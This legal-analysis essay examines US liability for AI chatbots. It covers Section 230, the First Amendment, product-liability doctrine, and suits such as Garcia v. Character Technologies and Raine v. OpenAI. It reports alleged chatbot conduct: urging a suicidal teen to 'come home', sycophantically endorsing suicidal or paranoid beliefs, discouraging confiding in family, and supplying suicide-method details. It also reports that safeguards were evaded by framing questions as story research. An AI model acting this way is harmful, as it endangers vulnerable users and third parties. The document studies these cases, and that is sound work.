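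A general warning helps a developer least after a specific complaint, because the developer can no longer plausibly say that it knew some answers would be wrong but could not know which. Walters never asked for a correction, but Starbuck and the Munich publishers did, and both say that similar falsehoods continued. Correcting a language model is harder than deleting a webpage, since the same claim can return in different words. In the Munich case, Google's later overviews even included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the disreputable company. The court still granted the injunction, because Google had not made a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the old accusations.

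## Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or protected speech

Before a court asks whether a chatbot was defective, the developer can argue that the chatbot is not a product, that Section 230 shields the company, or that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the claim. The product argument applies only to strict liability, while the other two can also defeat a negligence claim.

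The two defences are hard to combine, because Section 230 covers information that came from somebody else, while a free-speech defence is usually strongest for a company expressing its own message.

### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

The best-known case on dangerous information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng relied on a reference book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, to decide which of the wild mushrooms they had picked were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher.

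The court treated the physical book as a product, so a publisher could be strictly liable for poisonous ink. It held that the ideas and expression in the book were not a product, and the judges feared that strict liability for ideas would frighten authors and publishers into silence. The negligence claim against Putnam, which had neither written nor edited the book, also failed because a publisher has no general duty to check that its books are accurate.

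Winter and Zheng pointed out that courts had held Jeppesen, a company that publishes charts for pilots, strictly liable for information. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same appeals court considered a plane crash on the approach to Las Vegas. Every figure on Jeppesen's chart was correct, but the chart showed the approach from above and from the side, and the two drawings appeared to have the same scale even though one covered 15 miles and the other three. The court upheld a finding that the chart was defective, since its purpose was to let a pilot take in the information at a glance.

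*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) went further by holding Jeppesen liable for an accurate chart. The US government had designed a faulty landing procedure for an airport in Alaska, Jeppesen had charted it, and a cargo plane crashed. The court reasoned that Jeppesen had turned the government's text into a product of its own.

The *Winter* judges compared a pilot's chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. A pilot follows a chart without evaluating it, while a reader is supposed to think about what a book says. The judges also said that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

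A chatbot's explanation of why some mushrooms are poisonous resembles a page of the guide. But when someone uploads a photograph and asks whether a mushroom is safe, or gives a child's weight and asks for a dose, the chatbot is working more like a chart. The distinction is blurry, since Winter and Zheng had also used their book to identify mushrooms. Still, *Brocklesby* should worry developers, because it suggests that a company can be strictly liable for repackaging someone else's mistake in a form that people act on directly.

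### Software as a service

Companies also argue that software is a service. The 1998 revision of the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but it includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, reviewed the cases and found that courts have applied this definition to apps inconsistently. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California court thought Facebook was more like a service, but in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court held that the ride-hailing company's app was a product. The plaintiff in *Brookes* had been hit by a Lyft driver and said the app had distracted the driver, so the claim had nothing to do with any idea the app conveyed.

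In the California cases against it, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review. The Review predicted that this description would decide the case if the court accepted it. However, it would decide only the strict liability claims, because negligence law also applies to services. The EU has avoided this dispute by defining software as a product in legislation.

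### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, mainly so that websites would not have to answer for everything their users posted. A company can use it if three conditions hold:

- The company provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which almost any website or app does.
- The claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of some information.
- Someone else provided that information.

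The last condition is the hardest for a chatbot developer to meet. Under the statute, a company counts as a provider of information if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing that information. A chatbot developer trains the model that composes the answer, so it is hard to argue that the developer has no part in creating the text. At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it does not cover such text, though neither their statements nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court.

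The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges text written by third parties, and only when a user prompts it. Courts have already protected some automatic rearranging. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran the end of one court case, about indecency with a child, into the name of the plaintiff in the next, Colin O'Kroley. O'Kroley, who had nothing to do with the first case, sued for $19 trillion. He lost because Google had only shortened a page that somebody else had written.

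*O'Kroley* would help a developer whose chatbot quotes a webpage, but much less if the chatbot invents an accusation. Every word in O'Kroley's search result was on the original page, whereas the embezzlement that ChatGPT attributed to Mark Walters appeared nowhere in the lawsuit it was supposed to be summarising. A developer has a better argument based on user prompts when the user asked for the harmful content or wrote part of it. On Character.AI, users can create a character by supplying its name and description, but Garcia alleged that even these characters depended mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

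Plaintiffs had found ways around Section 230 before chatbots became common. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned Snapchat's speed filter, which let users add their current speed to a photo or video. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. Their parents said users believed the app would reward them for going over 100. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as a manufacturer with a duty to design a reasonably safe product. Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

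The content did matter in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old, Nylah Anderson, who died attempting it. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case the technology industry had regarded as helpful, in which the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be a platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if recommending a video is TikTok's own speech, it is not information provided by somebody else.

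Chatbot plaintiffs can draw on *Lemmon* if they can point to a dangerous feature, and on *Anderson* if their complaint is about the words themselves. Under *Anderson*, a developer that calls a chatbot's answers its own speech would give up Section 230 protection. But courts outside the Third Circuit do not have to follow that decision, and Section 230 still defeats claims about what users post. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit used Section 230 to reject a suit blaming Facebook posts for violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026).

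Section 230 also protects a company less if it must go through a trial before an appeals court will consider the defence. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), decided on August 10, the Ninth Circuit held that the statute provides a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Meta and TikTok therefore had no right to appeal immediately when the trial judge refused to dismiss claims against them.

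Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, object that the law's main benefit was to get weak cases dismissed before the legal bills forced websites to remove lawful content. They also point to its wording, "no cause of action may be brought". The digital-rights group EFF called the result absurd. The wording is a good argument against the ruling, but the panel had other reasons for dismissing the appeals, including that the trial judge had said she was willing to revisit Section 230 later. Under the ruling, an AI company that loses an early motion on Section 230 in a federal court in California will probably have to prepare for trial, unless the judges give special permission for an appeal.

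### The First Amendment

The First Amendment restricts the government, but it can also apply when a parent sues a company, because a damages award is a court order. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court has applied the amendment to awards that punish speech. Courts have relied on it to dismiss suits that blamed a death on a work of art. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music.

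Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, compared *Garcia* to earlier failed suits about music, films, television and video games in its motion to dismiss, which *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes. The company relied mainly on users' right to receive what the chatbot produces, rather than on a claim to be the speaker itself, and argued that users would lose that right if Garcia won. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that she sought a court order that would have fundamentally changed the chatbots, which would have affected users who had never been harmed.

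In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, Eric Goldman observes that relying on the audience's rights let the defendants avoid saying who had created the text, so they could still deny being the publisher in a later defamation case. The drawback, in his view, was that they gave up some of their strongest arguments and had to celebrate the rights of a child who had allegedly become addicted.

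Plaintiffs have several replies. One is that a chatbot's output is not speech, because no human decided to say it. This is probably the weakest, since the Supreme Court has protected audiences even when the speaker had no constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

A better reply is that speech can still lead to liability. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, noted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Matthew Bergman, who also represents Scott Winters, told the same publication that the idea of a minor having a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator" was repugnant. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals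 court held that the First Amendment did not bar the families of three murder victims from suing the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals.

That concession limits the use of *Rice* against a chatbot company, which will say that it never wanted anyone to get hurt. Defamation may be a better guide. In defamation cases, courts accept that a false statement is speech and then ask how much fault the plaintiff must prove before the Constitution allows damages. If judges treat chatbot injuries the same way, classifying the output as speech would make cases harder for plaintiffs to win, and might rule out liability without fault, but it would not bar every claim.

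Plaintiffs can also argue that they are suing over an app's design rather than its chatbots' words. An app that does not check its users' ages, for example, has that flaw whatever its chatbots say. This argument worked best in *Garcia*.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months. Some of the conversations were sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with a character called Daenerys. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the Daenerys chatbot that he could "come home" to her, and the chatbot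 urged him to. He then took his own life.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies that October, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both men had worked at Google before starting the company, and they returned there in 2024. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company.

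The defendants asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred it and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 she rejected most of their arguments, taking Garcia's allegations as true.

Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, images or words as products. Garcia complained about what the characters had said, but she also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, and had characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects like these, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She wrote that conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

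That last step is open to criticism because almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot depends on some design choice, so a lawyer could redescribe nearly every complaint about content as one about design. Goldman calls the distinction illusory and adds that app design is itself a form of expression. This seems too sweeping for age checks, which a company can add without changing any conversation with an adult. It is more convincing for the human mannerisms, such as the complaint's examples of characters stuttering and typing "Uhm", because that design is hard to separate from the words.

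Conway let the defendants assert their users' First Amendment right to receive information, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying it. But the defendants still had to show that the output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". They had compared the characters to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were similar. In her view, speech has to be expressive, and she doubted that a language model's output was.

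Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what is hateful. The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway was wrong to rely on this. FIRE had a point, because Barrett only raised the question, it concerned removing posts rather than writing text, and no other justice joined her opinion. Goldman said more bluntly that stringing words together is the definition of speech and that the only real question is who the speaker is.

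Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google on the theory that it had made a component of the app, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the design and helped to integrate its models (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*). The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, partly because Google employees had allegedly warned about the risks of an earlier model. Goldman worries that the component theory could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for what its customers build. But the allegations against Google were more specific than just supplying a model, and an ordinary supplier would have a better defence. The only claim Conway dismissed outright was for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

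Conway's product ruling covered the app, and only some of the claims against it. She also left the defendants free to argue again, with evidence, that the output was speech. Both sides have sometimes made the ruling sound broader than it was. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, for example, announced that Character.AI's language model is a product and that the First Amendment does not apply.

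No appeals court reviewed Conway's order. She refused in July 2025 to certify it for an immediate appeal, McWaters and Stubblefield note, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The deal was part of a package that also covered similar suits in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. It ended a case that Garcia might have lost on appeal, and it let the companies avoid a trial and the risk that an appeals court would turn one judge's provisional view into a precedent.

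### The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube

A jury considered the design theory two months later in a social media case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

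Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because Section 230 would have protected the companies from claims over videos and posts made by other users. Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform, so Section 230 should defeat the whole claim (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July.

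The verdict shows that jurors can accept a design theory, but it does not support *Garcia* on whether a chatbot is a product. In 2023 the California court handling these cases had ruled that social media platforms are not products under product liability law, but it let negligence claims continue. Kaley therefore won without strict liability. If a judge agrees with OpenAI that ChatGPT is a service, a plaintiff could likewise try a negligence claim.

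Chatbot cases differ from Kaley's in ways that help each side. Section 230 is a weaker defence for a chatbot developer than it was for Meta, because the developer's own model writes the harmful text. But a chatbot's design is also harder to separate from its content. A jury can blame autoplay without judging any video, because the feature works the same way whether the next video is about cookery or self-harm. A chatbot's alleged defects often include flattering users or discussing suicide with them, and a jury can hardly assess those without reading the conversation. The free-speech defence, which plaintiffs in social media cases can partly sidestep, may therefore matter more in chatbot cases.

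State governments have adopted the design theory too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026 and that eight of them sued OpenAI in October, with claims that often echoed those against Meta.

### Rulings since *Garcia*

No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech, and trial judges have mostly avoided both questions. In April 2026, for example, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. His decision concerned how far the suit overlapped with state court cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

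In her July ruling in *Starbuck v. Google*, Judge Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Her approach is not easy to reconcile with Conway's. Defamation law applies to statements, and Google accepted for its motion that an AI can make defamatory ones. If a chatbot's output can be a false statement about Robby Starbuck, it is difficult to explain why it would not be speech. Adams did not have to resolve this, and a court could reconcile the two approaches by saying that the output is speech but that the First Amendment does not protect all of it.

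Conway's doubts have some indirect support from a federal judge in California, who again refused to block a state law that bars social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without their parents' consent. The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what a user will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. It reasoned that calling a game addictive was much like saying that it was good at drawing players in, and that effective speech is still protected. Goldman criticised Conway for not discussing that decision. Neither case was about a chatbot, and a feed that ranks videos is less like ordinary speech than a program that answers in sentences.

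Another Florida case may produce a more direct answer. A widow is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, and that she has responded that the company cannot use the First Amendment as a shield.

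## Claims that a chatbot contributed to self-harm or violence

Even if a court treats a chatbot as a product and rejects the free-speech defence, the plaintiff still has to connect the chatbot to an injury that a person inflicted on themselves or someone else. Most suits of this kind are against OpenAI. None appears to have reached a jury, and most of the public information about the conversations comes from complaints, in which the plaintiffs chose which messages to quote.

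### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call it the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made Adam dependent on it, endorsed his suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

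According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, but ChatGPT kept talking to him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the Raines contrast this with OpenAI's practice of blocking users who ask for copyrighted material. The comparison helps them under the risk-utility test because it identifies an alternative design that OpenAI already had, but it is weaker evidence that the alternative would have been safer. Refusing to print song lyrics does a user little harm, while cutting off a suicidal teenager could leave him with nobody to talk to.

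The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. They now allege that OpenAI had once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that it relaxed this rule in May 2024 so that the model would stay in the conversation.

### The suits that followed

On November 6, 2025, two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven more suits in California. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawyers represented six adults and one 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey, and that four of the seven had died by suicide. The other three survived what Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) calls delusional disorders induced by ChatGPT. The survivors allege losses including involuntary hospitalization, ruined professional reputations and debt.

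The seven plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle their cases and *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, which named twelve cases from four counties. Under California's procedure, one judge decides the shared legal questions and supervises the exchange of evidence, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike in a class action. The order also paused all the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a new judge took over. The delay probably hurt the Raines most, because they had filed first.

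Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In August he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court does not appear to have set a date for a first trial or ruled on whether the claims are legally sufficient. Judges with many similar cases usually try one or two first, so that both sides can see how juries respond to the evidence. The Los Angeles court did this with the social media cases, starting with Kaley's.

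Cases involving four more people reached the San Francisco court on October 14, 2026. The lawyers expect these cases to join the coordinated group, according to Bernard and Hendrix. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a mentor and steered him towards the idea that life was suffering. Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March and asked ChatGPT whether he should act on them. ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

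The Habib case may be harder to manage alongside the earlier ones. When the first plaintiffs asked for coordination, they argued that their cases involved the same version of the same product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so Mathias must have had his last conversations with a newer model. His father will need evidence about that model's design and cannot rely only on what other plaintiffs learn about GPT-4o.

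The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October filed in their own states' courts. Like Florida, they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, which falls under consumer protection law. They can therefore win at least part of their cases without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which every family suing in San Francisco has to prove.

### The alleged design faults

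The petition that San Francisco Superior Court granted lists the features that allegedly made users dependent on ChatGPT. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. Training can encourage sycophancy because the people who grade answers tend to rate agreement highly. In ordinary use, it may only lead to undeserved praise for an essay, but a sycophantic model can also agree with a user who believes that his life is worthless or that his relatives are spying on him.

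The November plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update and admitted that the model had become too flattering. This shows that the company could detect and reverse sycophancy, but it is not direct evidence about the version Adam Raine used, because OpenAI released the update two weeks after he died.

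A second alleged fault is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. A language model composes each reply from the whole conversation so far, and hundreds of earlier messages can outweigh what it learned in safety training. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. The post will help plaintiffs show that the flaw existed and that OpenAI knew about it, but they will still have to show that it affected the conversations in their cases.

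The petition also objects to ChatGPT's imitation of human empathy, its tendency to prompt another reply, and its memory, which stores personal details and brings them into later conversations. These features are harder to call defects because many users like them. Memory helps someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals around an allergy, for example, though it may also lead a lonely person to depend on ChatGPT. Under the risk-utility test, plaintiffs will probably do better to propose narrow changes, such as switching off stored memories when someone mentions suicide, than to attack memory in general.

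Weak age checks are the easiest fault to correct without affecting adults. The attorneys general say OpenAI helped create a false impression of safety by giving its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. Mathias Habib began using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was about 12. But an age check would not have protected the six adults in the November suits.

The Raines also rely on the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's website. Jurors can probably decide without an expert that a homework tool should not help a child to die, but they may find it much harder to decide how an ordinary user expects a chatbot to respond to an adult's hundredth sad message.

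OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service may determine whether a jury hears about such changes. California bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. This gives OpenAI another reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service.

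### OpenAI's defences

In November 2025, OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blaming his "misuse" of it. OpenAI said that Adam had broken three rules in its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

The plaintiffs' lawyer Jay Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to act. The Raines have stronger arguments under California law. A manufacturer is responsible for misuse of its product that it could reasonably have foreseen, and OpenAI evidently foresaw this misuse, because it wrote a rule against it. The company also did not check Adam's age or ask his parents for consent. A minor in California can generally cancel a contract, so the terms would be a weak defence even if they contained a clear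 waiver. OpenAI may still persuade a jury to assign Adam some of the fault for evading the safeguards.

OpenAI also points to Adam's existing illness. It says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it and that he had asked people around him for help without success. Under tort law, a defendant must take the victim as it finds him, so a careless driver who hits someone with fragile bones pays for all the fractures. This rule would prevent OpenAI from escaping liability merely because a healthier user would have come to no harm. The Raines must still prove that ChatGPT made a difference, and they will lose if the jury thinks Adam would have died anyway.

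Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. By contrast, Carroll (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking until he attempted suicide. He can testify about what he believed at each stage, whereas the families of people who died have to reconstruct this from messages. His doctors may also have records of earlier manic episodes to compare with this one.

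OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it did not expect suicidal users. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the estimate also helps OpenAI dispute causation, because some people in such a large and troubled group would die whatever ChatGPT told them.

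OpenAI's third defence is that ChatGPT directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times. The Raines reply that it also told him he could avoid the safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story. The referrals resemble product warnings, so they would not necessarily excuse a dangerous design. A jury could see them as evidence that OpenAI tried hard to protect him, or that the software detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

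### Suicide as an intervening cause

The oldest defence is that the user's own act caused the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary decision that broke the causal chain between someone else's negligence and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for the death, because suicide was not a natural and probable result of its negligence.

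Courts have since made exceptions, including two that a California appeals court set out in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant is liable for a suicide if their negligence caused a mental condition in which the victim could not resist the impulse to die, but not if the victim understood the act and could have held back. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, whatever the victim's state of mind.

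Neither exception fits *Raine* neatly. Under the negligence exception, OpenAI can use any sign of planning as evidence that Adam was in control of his actions. The intentional exception helps explain why the Raines amended their complaint, but a company that relaxes a safety rule to keep people talking does not necessarily intend to distress them. The exceptions may better suit cases involving users with delusions, since those plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT itself made the users lose touch with reality.

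Another exception covers people whose job is to keep someone safe. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the Supreme Court of California held that a hospital treating a patient after a suicide attempt had to take reasonable precautions to prevent another. The same court refused to extend that duty to a church in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), where pastors had counselled a suicidal 24-year-old who later died by suicide. The judges distinguished the pastors from hospitals and professional therapists, and worried that liability would discourage people from offering informal help.

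*Nally* is probably OpenAI's best precedent, since many people use ChatGPT much like an informal counsellor. The plaintiffs can answer that *Nally* was about failing to prevent a death, whereas they allege that ChatGPT contributed to one. The court's worry about volunteers also applies less naturally to a company that sells subscriptions.

Criminal courts have sometimes accepted that words can cause a suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend over the phone to go through with his suicide when he hesitated. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and the petition in the ChatGPT cases cites that statute. It is difficult for the plaintiffs to show that OpenAI acted deliberately, because nobody there normally reads a conversation while it is happening,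 whereas Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was about to do.

The plaintiffs have a simpler argument than these exceptions. OpenAI built safeguards for suicidal users because it expected that some of them might otherwise come to harm. If those safeguards were defective, a user's suicide is the harm they were supposed to prevent, and it would be odd to treat it as an unforeseeable break in causation. A judge may find this more persuasive for a child than for an adult, because the law expects less self-control from children. The *Scheffer* rule is still a serious obstacle, and OpenAI could raise it before trial in every case that involves a death.

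### When the user harms somebody else

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His conversations with ChatGPT have led to two suits, one by First County Bank over Adams's death, in the coordinated state proceedings, and one by Soelberg's estate, mainly over his suicide, in federal court.

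Judge Seeborg cited this difference when he refused to pause the federal suit (Daily Journal, 2026). The bank's case avoids several of OpenAI's defences because Adams had not agreed to the terms of use and nobody can say that she misused ChatGPT. But the bank has to show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not its customer, and that Soelberg's crime did not break the causal chain.

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people, raise the same issues. The widow of one victim has sued, and so has a survivor, Reese Gourley, whose federal suit names OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI moved to dismiss the widow's suit in September 2026, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had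 no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

OpenAI's argument is stronger against the claim that it should have called the police, because American tort law does not generally require anyone to control a dangerous person or warn that person's victims. A plaintiff who made only that claim would need an exception to the rule. But the widow also alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack and encouraged it, which would make OpenAI responsible for adding to the danger. If she can meet the foreseeable-risk test that the court applied in *Garcia*, she does not need a special duty to warn.

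A deliberate crime by someone else can still break the causal chain if the defendant had no reason to expect it. Much will depend on what the gunman typed. It would support OpenAI's position if he asked only a few factual questions that any search engine could answer, but a conversation that connected weapons to a crowded place on campus would support the widow's.

### Whether the duty of therapists should apply to OpenAI

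The best-known exception to the rule that there is no duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

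The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if, by professional standards, the therapist should have reached that conclusion. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

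California later narrowed the rule in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable person. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), although Florida law now requires psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police. *Tarasoff* therefore helps the Florida State plaintiffs less than it would help Adams's estate in California, since ChatGPT allegedly discussed Adams with the man who killed her.

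There is a reasonable case for extending the duty to AI companies. Like a therapist, OpenAI may learn about a planned attack when nobody else does, and it can act with little effort. It already scans conversations for threats. OpenAI said in its August 2025 blog post that human reviewers examined conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that it might contact the police if they found an imminent threat. American law often requires anyone who volunteers to protect others to use reasonable care, at least when somebody relies on that protection or carelessness increases the danger.

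The case against treating OpenAI like a therapist starts with the differences between them. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom are writing crime novels or venting about a boss. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and one in a million, or 800 people, is planning an attack. Software that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in a thousand would flag 720 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be dangerous.

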